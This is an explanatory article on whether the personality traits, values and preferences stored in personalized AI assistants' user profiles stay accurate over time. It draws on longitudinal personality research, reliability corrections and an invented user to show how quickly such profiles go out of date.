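# How stable are the user traits and values that personalized AI models rely on?

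## What a user model contains and what it means for a trait to be stable

Personalized AI models are language models that fit their answers to the person asking. They rely on what developers call a user model or profile, which is whatever an assistant stores about a user and adds to the language model's input along with the question. Two people who ask the same thing can therefore get different answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems that keep such a memory between sessions.

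Take an invented user, Ruth, whose assistant built her profile in December 2024. Two years later it still contains these lines:

- Nurse, works nights on a surgical ward
- Vegetarian
- Wants short answers
- Organised (conscientiousness 3.7 out of 5)
- Outgoing (extraversion 4.0 out of 5)
- Puts security ahead of adventure

Some of them may no longer be true. Ruth could have changed her job or her diet in a week, and she would know if she had. The lower half of the list is harder to check. Suppose she fills in a personality questionnaire today and scores 2.5 on extraversion. She may have become more withdrawn, or either this score or the earlier one may have been off. If she did change, the assistant may not have picked this up from two years of her messages. Whether the person changed, whether the measurement was noisy and whether the assistant noticed are separate questions that need different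 evidence.

### Forms of user model

The simplest user model is a list of saved notes, which the system pastes into the prompt along with instructions for using them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reproduces two sets of these instructions. One tells the model to use a memory where it is clearly relevant and not to force others in. The other tells it to look for a connection to the user's background in every query, and to leave a memory out only if it is completely unrelated and would mislead. An outdated note does more damage under the second set, since an old "vegetarian" note may then affect restaurant suggestions for a colleague's leaving party.

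When the list of memories no longer fits in the prompt, the system has to choose which ones to include. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a system that stores each memory with tags, links to five related memories and a timestamp, without which nobody could tell a recent memory from an outdated one. Each memory also has an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the system retrieves the memories whose embeddings are closest to that of the current question. It also keeps a profile with fixed categories, which a language model fills in and refines as conversations go on.

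A written summary replaces the separate notes with one text. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to maintain a readable memory of about 2,000 tokens (word pieces). The model reads the conversation history in chunks, writing a new memory at each step from the current chunk and the previous memory. It then answers questions from the final memory alone, which takes a sixteenth of the input that the full history would. Anything the model drops at one step, including the evidence for a claim, is missing from every later memory. Most claims in such a summary are inferences, because users seldom state their preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with an email that reveals what they eat.

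Summaries also differ in whether they are updated. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 participants talked to a model about their relationships. In one condition, the model received a summary of earlier sessions, which the researchers regenerated at the end of each day. In another, it received the same persona every day, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from an intake survey of psychological scales, life events and hobbies. The persona replaced scores with phrases, such as "often stays on task" for a 4 out of 5, which hid how precise the original scores were.

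Some systems do keep the numbers. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaVLM*, store five personality scores, each from 1 to 5. After every turn the system infers a fresh set of scores from the user's latest message and blends it with the stored set:

new score = λ × stored score + (1 − λ) × inferred score

The update weight, 1 − λ, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new observation by which the estimate moves. If λ is 0.9, the stored extraversion score is 4.0, and a new message is scored at 2.0, the updated score is 3.8. Nie and colleagues start λ low and let it rise, so early messages change the profile a lot and later ones barely change it. This suits a user whose traits stay the same, but not one who changes in her second year, when new messages have little effect. The system also keeps only the latest scores, so there are no older ones to compare them with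 to detect drift. It converts the scores back into words before the model uses them.

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for doubt by keeping five competing hypotheses about the user, each written in plain language and given a weight. When the user picks one of several answers, a language model estimates how probable that choice was under each hypothesis, and the system multiplies the hypothesis's weight by that probability. Suppose "wants concise steps" and "wants the background explained" start with equal weights. If the user's choice had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, the first ends up with four times the weight of the second. The system also separates what the user wants in the current session from what she wants across sessions, and sessions with little or ambiguous evidence count for less in the long-term record.

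The least readable form is a learned vector. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) compresses a user's history into a small matrix whose size doesn't depend on the length of the history. In one set-up it holds about 65,000 numbers per user. For each question, a network that all users share picks out the relevant parts of the matrix and turns them into "soft prompts", vectors placed before the question as if they were words. The language model's own weights don't change. On a multiple-choice benchmark with 20 users, this method did better than text retrieval on questions about how a preference had evolved (67% correct against 54%) but worse on recalling facts (36% against 53%). Ruth could hardly correct an entry in the matrix the way she would delete a sentence, although Das and colleagues describe it as interpretable. Developers can also train a small set of extra model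 weights for each user, which *IntPro* (2026) classifies separately from embeddings and external memories.

### Traits, values, preferences and states

How long a profile stays accurate depends less on its form than on what kind of thing each line describes.

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way. Ruth is conscientious, so she plans her shifts weeks ahead and pays bills the day they come. A value is a broad goal that a person treats as a guide in life. Ruth values security, and she turned down a better-paid agency job because the contract was short. A preference is a liking for particular options or a ranking among them, such as Ruth's taste for short answers over long ones. A state is how a person thinks, feels or behaves at one moment or in one situation, such as when Ruth is curt and wants to be left alone after twelve hours on the ward.

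An assistant observes only a user's states, meaning how the user feels and behaves at a given moment. Everything else in the profile is either inferred from those states or taken from self-descriptions, which the user also wrote in a particular state. A system that infers low agreeableness from one curt message is treating a temporary state as a stable trait.

Traits and values are easy to confuse because the same word often names both. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) uses kindness to distinguish them. The trait is a tendency to act kindly, while the value is a goal of being kind that matters to the person. People can value kindness without tending to act kindly.

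For traits, most researchers use the Big Five. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* traces the model to two lines of work, one that combed the vocabularies of many languages for words describing people, and one that looked for clusters among the answers to personality questionnaires. The five are:

- Openness: curiosity, imagination, a liking for new ideas
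- Conscientiousness: order, self-discipline, reliability
- Extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, energy
- Agreeableness: compassion, respect, trust in others
- Neuroticism: proneness to anxiety, low mood and irritation (its opposite is emotional stability)

A trait score comes from a questionnaire. The Big Five Inventory-2, which Lake and colleagues used, has 60 statements, 12 for each trait, that people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait is divided into three narrower facets.

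For values the standard scheme is that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined them as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, give the original ten:

- Self-direction: independent thought and action
- Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge
- Hedonism: pleasure
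- Achievement: success by social standards
- Power: status, and control over people and resources
- Security: safety and stability, for oneself and for society
- Conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms
- Tradition: commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion
- Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- Universalism: tolerance, and concern for all people and for nature

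Schwartz's ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while opposite values conflict in everyday decisions. Schwartz always held that the borders between values were arbitrary, like those between colours, and the 2012 paper redrew them to get 19 narrower values.

People tend to rate nearly all values as important, so Lake and colleagues showed respondents 21 sets of five values and had them choose the most and least important in each. The resulting scores measure priorities, since one value can rise only if others fall. "Ruth values security" therefore carries little information unless we know what she would give up for it.

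### Four kinds of stability

"Personality is stable" can mean at least four things, and a finding about one is little evidence about the others. The table has invented scores for Ruth and three other people. For now, we assume the scores contain no measurement error.

| | Conscientiousness 2024 | Conscientiousness 2026 | Extraversion 2024 | Extraversion 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
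| Ingrid | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Tom | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Ruth | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.95 | 3.55 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another. Researchers measure it by the correlation between scores on the two occasions. For conscientiousness the correlation is exactly 1, even though all four people each changed by 0.6 points, so every stored score from 2024 is now wrong.

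Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score, usually given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. Conscientiousness rose by about one SD. Average extraversion did not change, although Karim gained 1.5 points and Ruth lost 1.5. The correlation between extraversion scores in 2024 and 2026 is zero, so knowing who was outgoing in 2024 doesn't help predict who is outgoing in 2026.

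Individual-level change is how far one person's score moves beyond what measurement error would produce. Profile stability is how far the order of traits or values within one person stays the same. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates rank order with whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and profile with whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. In the table, Ruth was more outgoing than organised in 2024 and is now more organised than outgoing, so her profile has reversed, while Tom's has not.

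In real samples too, the average level of a trait and people's ranking on it can differ in stability. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* (Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues, 2016) tested 234 Spanish pupils at 12 and again at 15. Average neuroticism hardly changed (0.06 SD), but the correlation between the two ages was only .42, and more than a fifth of the pupils changed by more than measurement error would explain, some up and some down. Conscientiousness had a similar correlation, .45, but its average fell by 0.81 SD. In an older group, the medical students in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, average agreeableness rose by 0.72 SD between the first and sixth years, with a correlation of .50, while average openness hardly changed (−0.03 SD), with a correlation of .62.

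Profile stability is the least studied of the four and the hardest to measure. One method correlates a person's five trait scores at one date with their scores at the other; among the Spanish pupils, the median correlation was .58. Another method computes the distance between the two profiles and splits it into elevation (all scores went up or down), scatter (the scores spread out or bunched together) and shape (the order and spacing of the traits changed). Using this second method, Ibáñez and colleagues found at least one of these changes in about 10% of pupils over three years. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed American college students for a year and a half. They found no linear change in the average of any trait, but counted about half of the students as having changed profile, 35% of them in shape.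 That share is five times the Spanish team's, despite a stricter cut-off and a shorter interval. Differences in age and questionnaire may explain some of the gap. Both teams also had to simulate what the profiles of unchanged people would look like under measurement error, so their counts depend on how accurate those simulations are.

### Reliability and the correction for noise

Questionnaire scores contain error because people misread statements, answer in a hurry, or are in a bad mood that day. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences rather than measurement error, so at .80, a fifth of the variance is noise. Good Big Five questionnaires reach about .80 or higher, though more detailed profiles are noisier. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* measures reliability by how well answers to the statements for each trait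 agree. It reports values near or above .80 for the five broad traits but under .60 for some of the narrower facets, which have four statements each.

Noise makes people look less stable than they are, because random error at either date shuffles the ranking. The remedy goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* states the relation behind it: the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Turned round, this gives the correction for attenuation:

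corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2)

Suppose extraversion scores two years apart correlate at .60 and the questionnaire has a reliability of .80 both times. Correcting for measurement error means dividing .60 by the square root of .80 × .80, or .80, which gives a correlation of .75. So a good part of the apparent change in people's rank order was measurement error.

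The correction can be very inaccurate when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports a simulation based on realistic values from laboratory tasks that are much noisier than personality questionnaires. The true correlation was .80, but the corrected estimates ranged from .38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The corrected value also depends on which measure of reliability is used. If a bad mood shifts all twelve answers in the same direction, they still agree well with one another, so a measure based on agreement within one sitting counts the mood as a real difference between people.

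No such correction exists for a single person, so the best one can do is compare the change with the expected size of the error. The reliable change index, which Ibáñez and colleagues used, divides the difference between a person's two scores by the standard error of that difference. With an SD of 0.7 and a reliability of .85, plausible figures for a Big Five scale, the standard error is 0.7 × √(2 × 0.15), or about 0.38, and a change has to exceed roughly 0.75 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. Ruth's drop of 1.5 in extraversion easily exceeds that threshold, but her gain of 0.6 in conscientiousness does not, and neither does anyone else's in the table. In a sample of a thousand people, errors would largely cancel, and an average gain of 0.6 would be far too large to attribute to chance. Researchers can therefore be sure that a group has changed even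 when they can't identify any individual member who has.

Change scores are noisier than the scores they come from, because subtraction removes much of what is stable and keeps the errors from both dates. If each score has a reliability of .85 and the two correlate at .70, error makes up half the variance in the differences (0.15/0.30), so their reliability is only .50. This may partly explain an odd result in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who also had friends and relatives rate the students. The students' self-ratings agreed well with the others' ratings at the start, but the changes students reported in themselves had no detectable relation to the changes others reported in them. Either people who know someone well miss the change, or the students changed too little in eighteen months for it to be distinguished from measurement error. An assistant is also an outside observer, and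 it usually has less information about a person than a friend or relative does.

### Which stability matters for which use

Rank-order stability is the right measure when a system compares a user with others, for instance to recommend what similar people liked or to describe her as more organised than most. In the table, Ruth is the most conscientious of the four in both 2024 and 2026, but her 2024 score of 3.7 out of 5 is no longer accurate. A high correlation is evidence only that comparisons between users still hold.

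An assistant that serves one person over time mostly needs statements about that person rather than comparisons with other people. It has to know how outgoing Ruth is now, which is a matter of individual-level change, and which of her values she puts first when two conflict, which is a matter of profile stability. Mean-level change can help as a default when nothing newer is available: if people of Ruth's age typically gain in conscientiousness, an old score is probably a little low. But when she asks whether to leave the ward for a riskier job, the answer depends on whether she still ranks security above stimulation, not on whether she values security more than Tom does.

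## Whether people keep their place relative to others on personality traits

Adults mostly keep their place relative to others on personality traits over a few years, but much less so over a lifetime. When researchers test people six or seven years apart, they typically find correlations between .55 and .75, which are below 1 partly because of measurement error. Over the fifty years from adolescence to retirement, the correlation falls to between .2 and .3. How long an assistant can keep describing a user as more outgoing than most people therefore depends on how old the score is and how old the user was when tested.

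### Stability at different ages

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) gives the best-known estimates. It combines 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies, which test the same people more than once, and estimates the correlation at each age for a common interval of 6.7 years. The correlation was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. These figures suggest that people's rank relative to others becomes more stable until midlife, so a college student's personality profile goes out of date much faster than a middle-aged person's.

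Newer studies confirm that stability rises early in life, but not that it keeps rising through adulthood. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005, pooled rank-order results from 189 samples and 178,503 people. Stability increased through childhood and adolescence, levelled off in young adulthood and showed little sign of rising after age 25. If that is right, a 28-year-old's rank is about as stable as a 55-year-old's.

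The evidence is less consistent for people around 20. Among the American college students whom Nguyen and colleagues followed, most traits, though not neuroticism or openness, correlated more weakly between the first two waves of testing than between the last two. This could be because the students' personalities were still settling, but people may also answer more consistently once they know a questionnaire. The Swiss medical students in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, who were 21 on average when they started, showed no comparable increase. Their scores correlated at .68 on average over the first three years and at .69 over the next three.

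Stability may fall again later in life. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) used two national panels, which survey the same people repeatedly over years, covering 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans. Each panel had measured personality four times. In Australia, stability clearly rose until midlife and declined past age 50. The German results were more mixed but generally followed the same inverted U shape. This shape appeared whether the researchers compared scores four, eight or twelve years apart.

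Part of the disagreement probably comes from who stays in a study. Seifert and colleagues found that changes in health accounted for the decline in old age. Sick people are also more likely to miss later waves, so excluding everyone with missing data leaves a healthier group, in which the decline is smaller or absent. The results of a meta-analysis therefore depend on how each study handled its dropouts.

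The 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds in a meta-analysis also mostly come from different studies, which used different questionnaires. If the studies of older people used longer and more reliable ones, retest correlations would rise with age even if people's ranks were no more stable. The 2022 meta-analysis notes that many of the early studies were small and used measures only loosely related to the Big Five. A panel avoids this problem by giving everyone the same questions, though usually very few of them. The German panel has three statements per trait (Schimmack, 2019, *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years*), so its scores are noisy. If older people answer less consistently than younger ones, noise alone could lower the correlations at older ages.

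The two recent results may also differ less than they appear to. If stability rises gently until age 50 and then falls, but dropout hides part of the fall, the pattern would be hard to tell from a plateau. Age differences among adults may also matter little over short intervals. Lucas and Donnellan (2011), in *Personality Development Across the Life Span*, tested 20,434 Germans twice, four years apart, and found relatively strong stability in every age group. An assistant should certainly trust an old profile less if the user was a teenager when it was made. It is much less clear that it should treat a 30-year-old differently from a 60-year-old, unless the older user's health has changed.

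The 2022 meta-analysis also found that narrow facets, such as assertiveness within extraversion, and measures of maladaptive traits were less stable than the broad traits. Some of this difference is probably measurement noise. The least reliable facets of the Japanese questionnaire had reliabilities under .60, so their scores wouldn't be expected to correlate above .60 over time even if nobody changed. Still, the more specific a trait in a user's profile is, the less an assistant should rely on an old score for it.

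### How the correlation falls with time

People's rankings change more over longer intervals, although the rate differs a lot between samples. The medical students' scores correlated at .56 on average over the full six years, compared with nearly .70 over each half. The students were young and attended a single medical school, and most had passed a competitive examination to stay there. People in such a group tend to be more alike than the general population, which by itself lowers correlations.

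*Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) reports higher correlations over a longer period. The study tested 1,110 Mexican-origin adults up to six times across 12 years, and the correlations ranged from .66 to .80, depending on the trait. The longer period can't explain the higher correlations, so the samples must differ in some other way. Age is the obvious candidate, since half of these adults were 38 or older at the first wave. The study also matters because most of the evidence on personality change comes from educated, middle-class white Americans and Western Europeans.

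Few studies cover much longer intervals, and in those, how personality was measured becomes as important as the length of the interval. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, by Damian, Spengler and colleagues, compared the self-ratings of 1,795 Americans in high school with their self-ratings 50 years later. The average correlation was .23, or .31 after correction for measurement error. The correction is uncertain because it relies partly on short-term retests of a separate group of only 38 people.

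Damian and colleagues compared their result with a 2005 forecast by Fraley and Roberts, who had used shorter studies to predict stability over very long periods. Fraley and Roberts expected that if the first test was in adolescence, the uncorrected correlation would fall to about .20 and then stay there, because some influences on personality, such as genes, last for life. None of their data spanned more than 30 years, so the correlation of .23 that Damian and colleagues found after 50 years supports the forecast beyond the period it was based on.

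With only two measurements, however, we can't tell whether the participants changed places mostly before they were 30 or gradually throughout their lives. Studies that start later in life suggest that much of the change happened in the early years. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) describes one in which 99 men took the same personality test in middle age and again 30 years later. The correlations between their two scores on each of the test's 13 scales ranged from .28 to .74.

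The study by Harris and colleagues covered 63 years, the longest span of any study they knew of, and found almost no stability. In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils aged about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness, using one five-point item for each. In 2013, 174 of the pupils, by then about 77, rated themselves on the same items and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the positive correlations with the teachers' ratings was statistically significant, and the largest was .12.

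This is weak evidence that personality at 14 is unrelated to personality at 77 because, as Damian and colleagues point out, different people did the rating at the two ages. Even at 77, participants' self-ratings correlated at only .26 to .48 with ratings of them by friends or relatives. Suppose that teachers' ratings and pupils' self-ratings would have correlated at .35 in 1950, and that the true stability was .31, the corrected figure from the American study. The teachers' ratings should then correlate with the self-ratings 63 years later at .35 × .31, or about .11. Harris and colleagues analysed 171 people after excluding three with dementia, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±.15, so they could easily have missed a correlation of that size.

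The Scottish design had other weaknesses. Teachers tended to give better ratings to pupils with higher IQs, and the pupils who took part again in old age had been more dependable than average, so they varied less. Harris and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the differences between groups of raters, and estimated a stability of .26 for "stability of moods" and .22 for conscientiousness. Only the estimate for moods was significant, and they acknowledge that the model's strong assumptions make it easier to find stability.

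The choice of rater can affect how stable a trait appears. In a cohort of Hawaiian schoolchildren that Harris and colleagues also discuss, teachers' ratings of the children's agreeableness correlated at .08 with their self-ratings some 40 years later, but at .19 with interviewers' ratings of them as adults. Similarly, if an assistant infers Ruth's extraversion from her messages in 2024 and she fills in a questionnaire in 2026, the rater has changed as well as the date, so a gap between the two scores is poor evidence that she became more withdrawn.

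### Noise, a fixed part and a drifting part

The usual correction for measurement error needs a separate estimate of reliability, but with three waves of data researchers can estimate reliability from the correlations themselves. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) explains the method, which Heise published in 1969. Real changes build up, so if scores reflected only real change, the correlation between waves 1 and 3 should equal the correlation between waves 1 and 2 times the correlation between waves 2 and 3. Noise lowers all three correlations by the same factor, so it affects the product twice but the correlation between waves 1 and 3 only once. Dividing the product by that correlation therefore gives the reliability.

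For the medical students, for example, the average correlations were .675 for the first half of the course, .692 for the second and .564 for the whole. Multiplying the correlations for the two halves gives .467, and dividing that by .564 gives a reliability of about .83. Dividing .564 by .83 then gives a noise-free stability of .68 over six years. By this estimate, noise accounts for a little over a quarter of the gap between .56 and a perfect correlation, and real change accounts for the rest.

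Replication Index applied the same method to a national study of Americans in midlife, with three waves about ten years apart. Extraversion correlated at .87 over the first decade, .90 over the second and .85 over the whole period. The correlations for neuroticism were .78, .80 and .72. These correlations were already free of some of the noise in individual questions. After Heise's correction, the stability of the five traits over 20 years was between .83 and .92, or more than .99 per year.

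An older review by James Conley had put annual stability at .98 rather than .99, a small difference that compounds over time. An annual stability of .99 gives a correlation of .82 after 20 years and .61 after 50, while .98 gives .67 and .36. Conley, commenting under the post, suggested that the new figures were too high because people had answered the same questionnaire each time, whereas his own estimate assumed comparable but not identical tests.

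A more basic problem with Heise's method is that it assumes everything about a person's rank drifts, so that the correlation would eventually reach zero. If part of personality never changes, the correlation between the first and last waves will also be higher than the product of the two correlations between adjacent waves, and the method will count changes that fade quickly as noise. Three waves of data aren't enough to tell whether the difference comes from noise or from a part of personality that never changes.

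Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, got round this by combining many studies with different intervals. Their model divides the differences between people's scores into error, a part that never changes and a part that drifts. The correlation between two scores t years apart is then:

r(t) = rel × [(1 − c) + c × s^t]

Here rel is the reliability, c is the share of the reliable differences that drifts, and s is the stability of that drifting part from one year to the next. When t is zero, the expression in square brackets is 1 and only noise keeps the correlation below 1. As t grows, s^t shrinks towards zero and the correlation falls towards its minimum, rel × (1 − c), which comes from the differences that don't drift. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu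 and colleagues (2025) later applied the same model to people's willingness to take risks.

Anusic and Schimmack attributed 83% of the reliable differences in personality traits to the fixed part and 17% to the drifting part. The drifting part was much larger for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, at 42% to 56%. Writing about the meta-analysis in 2019, Schimmack put the split for personality at about 70% fixed and 30% drifting, with an annual stability of only .3 for the drifting part.

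Schimmack then fitted a similar model to four waves of the German panel, from 2005 to 2017. The fixed part ranged from 64% for conscientiousness to 74% for extraversion, close to the 2019 description of the meta-analysis. But the drifting part was far more persistent. Its annual stability ranged from .65 for agreeableness to .79 for neuroticism and openness. The table compares the formula's results for the two sets of values, assuming a reliability of .80.

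| Years between scores | Meta-analysis, as described in 2019 (c = .30, s = .3) | German panel, rounded (c = 1/3, s = .7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .63 | .72 |
| 2 | .58 | .66 |
| 6 | .56 | .56 |
| 12 | .56 | .54 |
| 50 | .56 | .53 |

Both columns end at nearly the same values, but they differ in how long a change lasts, which affects how often an assistant should measure again. Suppose Ruth was unusually sociable in 2024, half an SD above her own long-run level. After two years, 9% of that difference would remain if annual stability were .3, and about half if it were .7. In both cases the best guess about Ruth moves back towards her long-run level, so an average of several old scores can be a better guide than any single score.

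The bottom row of the table is clearly wrong for people first tested in their teens. The formula gives a correlation above .50 after 50 years, but Damian and colleagues observed .23. Schimmack's estimates come from adults followed for 12 years, and the part of a trait that stays fixed over that period may still change over a lifetime, especially one that includes growing up. The model has a similar problem over shorter periods. In the meta-analytic version, the drifting part has vanished well before ten years, so correlations over 10 and 20 years should be the same, but in the American midlife study the 20-year ones were lower. Replication Index concluded that the model overestimates the fixed part. It is safer to read "fixed" as "changing too slowly to detect during the study".

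Some of the fixed part may not be personality. Schimmack separated the traits from the tendency to describe oneself in a flattering light, and found that this tendency had a fixed part of 64%, about as large as that of the traits. Studies that correlate raw questionnaire scores can't separate the two, so people who always rate themselves generously will look stable partly because their way of answering is stable.

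### What a correlation of .6 means for one user

All these correlations describe groups, but they can also be used to forecast one person's score. Suppose the correlation is .6 and the average extraversion score is 3.3, with an SD of 0.7. Ruth's 4.0 in 2024 was then one SD above average. The best forecast of her next score is the correlation times that distance, which is 0.6 SD above average, or about 3.7. We should expect her score to fall even if the average stays the same, because an unusually high score partly reflects luck and a temporary high.

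The forecast is also imprecise. Scores of people who started where Ruth did will spread around it with an SD of √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8 of the original SD. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of these people will score between −0.2 and +1.4 SD, or 3.2 to 4.3 on the questionnaire. 77% of them will still be more outgoing than average, but only 31% will be at least a full SD above average again.

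Ruth's new score of 2.5 is well outside that range. Only about one in 70 people with her starting score would score that low, so an assistant would have good reason to ask her about it. But if a company had a million users who started at 4.0, roughly 15,000 of them would have dropped to 2.5 or lower and would still have profiles that list them as outgoing.

A better questionnaire would narrow the range only modestly. With a reliability of .80, the correlation corrected for measurement error is .75, so two perfectly accurate measurements would still leave a spread of 0.66 SD, compared with 0.8 SD for the real ones. Most of the uncertainty about Ruth comes from people changing by different amounts, which a more accurate score from 2024 would not reduce.

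For a system that compares users with each other, the more useful number is how often two people stay in the same order. Again assuming bell-shaped scores, the probability for two people picked at random is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = .6 and the arcsine in radians, the formula gives a 70% probability that two people keep their order, compared with 50% by chance. So if we know only that Ruth scored higher than another user in 2024, there is a 30% chance that she now scores lower. A correlation of .8 raises the probability of keeping the order to 80%, and the .23 that Damian and colleagues found over 50 years lowers it to 57%. People who started far apart are less likely to swap places than people who started close together.

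Ruth's stored number can also go out of date because the average changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found that average trait levels change over the lifespan about as much as life satisfaction or income. A correlation also doesn't measure how many people would give the same answer again. In one survey that *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) analyses, answers to a question about financial risk correlated at .47 over two years, and 41% of people chose a different answer the second time.

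## How far personality moves with age and who moves most

The average level of a personality trait changes by about 0.02 SD a year. That adds up over a lifetime but hardly affects a profile that is two or three years old. Individuals change much more than the average does, some up and some down, and age and life events don't help much in predicting the direction. Most people think of personality as more fixed than other parts of life, so users may not tell an assistant when theirs has changed.

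### Average change over a lifetime

Wright and colleagues estimated the average level of each Big Five trait at every age from 15 to 90. They combined data from eight panels in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, covering 166,971 people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire at least once. No panel followed anyone for 75 years, so they pieced the lifetime curve together from people of different generations.

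If 70-year-olds tested in 2015 are less open than 30-year-olds, they may have become less open with age, or people born around 1945 may always have been less open. Testing the same people repeatedly helps, but they all live through the same years, so the effect of a recession or a pandemic could look like ageing. Because age is the survey year minus the year of birth, the effects of age, birth year and survey year can't be separated without some assumption. Wright and colleagues assume that gradual, long-run change comes from age, while generations and survey years only add irregular ups and downs. Their model estimates an average for each year of age and lets each of 20 birth cohorts, each survey year and each person deviate from it. If every generation had been slightly more open than the one before, the model's estimates of ageing would probably include part of that trend.

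The study reports change in two ways. Net change is the difference between the averages at ages 15 and 90. Cumulative change is the sum of the sizes of the yearly changes between those ages, regardless of direction. A trait that rises by 0.3 SD and later falls by 0.3 SD has a net change of zero and a cumulative change of 0.6 SD. The table gives both measures for the five traits and some of the other characteristics in the study.

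| | Net change, age 15 to 90 (SD) | Cumulative change (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.51 | 1.38 |
| Self-esteem | +0.22 | 1.43 |
| Personal income | +0.46 | 2.28 |
| Self-rated health | −1.48 | 1.53 |
| Health limitations | +1.99 | 2.20 |

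Cumulative change ranges from 0.017 SD per year for extraversion to 0.026 SD per year for conscientiousness. Over a lifetime, personality traits change about as much as life satisfaction, self-esteem or income, but their net change is much smaller than that of health. Depending on the trait, only two to four of the 27 other characteristics had a significantly larger net change. These changes are measured relative to the differences between people, so a rise of 0.46 SD in income can be a lot of money because incomes differ enormously.

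The cumulative figures are probably too high. They add up the size of each yearly change regardless of direction, so errors in the yearly averages don't cancel, and a trait whose true average stayed flat would still show some cumulative change. When Wright and colleagues used only the four American panels, cumulative change in the five traits came out at 2.9 to 4.0 SD, roughly twice as high or more. They had to extrapolate for many missing ages and advise caution about these results. In the American panels, the net declines in extraversion and openness stayed about the same, but the net changes in the other three traits shrank to about 0.1 SD or less.

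*Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, found that people become more conscientious and emotionally stable with age, especially between 20 and 40. It also split extraversion into social dominance (assertiveness), which rises in young adulthood, and social vitality (sociability), which falls in old age. A single extraversion score can hide both changes. The updated meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change*, pooled average changes from 276 samples and 242,542 people. It found slightly smaller changes overall but a larger and more consistent rise in emotional stability.

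Extraversion falls by about 0.01 SD a year on average, so ageing alone would have lowered Ruth's score of 4.0 by less than 0.02 points in two years. The averages change faster at some ages, but the largest change in a single year, a rise of 0.11 SD in conscientiousness, was only 0.08 points on a questionnaire with an SD of 0.7. An assistant would therefore gain very little by adjusting a recent score for age.

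### Why an analysis of German data found little change

Schimmack concluded that the German panel shows no evidence of systematic personality change in adulthood. That panel is also the largest of the eight that Wright and colleagues used, so the disagreement can't simply be about German data. The table below compares Schimmack's results with the changes that Wright and colleagues' average net rates would produce over the same number of years.

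| | German panel, 2005 to 2017 (SD) | Wright and colleagues' net rate × 12 years (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Openness | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.26 | +0.08 |

The changes in the German panel are larger than those in the right-hand column for three of the five traits and smaller for extraversion and openness. The two analyses largely agree on how much the average person's traits change in a decade. But Schimmack calls shifts of this size small and inconsistent over 12 years, while Wright and colleagues call similar yearly rates notable because they continue for 75 years.

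The two analyses do disagree about direction, with conscientiousness and agreeableness falling in Schimmack's but rising over the lifespan in the other. One likely reason is that Schimmack reported a single average for adults of all ages, in which gains among the young and losses among the old can cancel out. Wright and colleagues' figures for conscientiousness imply rises totaling about 1.2 SD and falls totaling about 0.7 SD over a lifetime, so the average change in a mixed-age group depends heavily on how old its members are.

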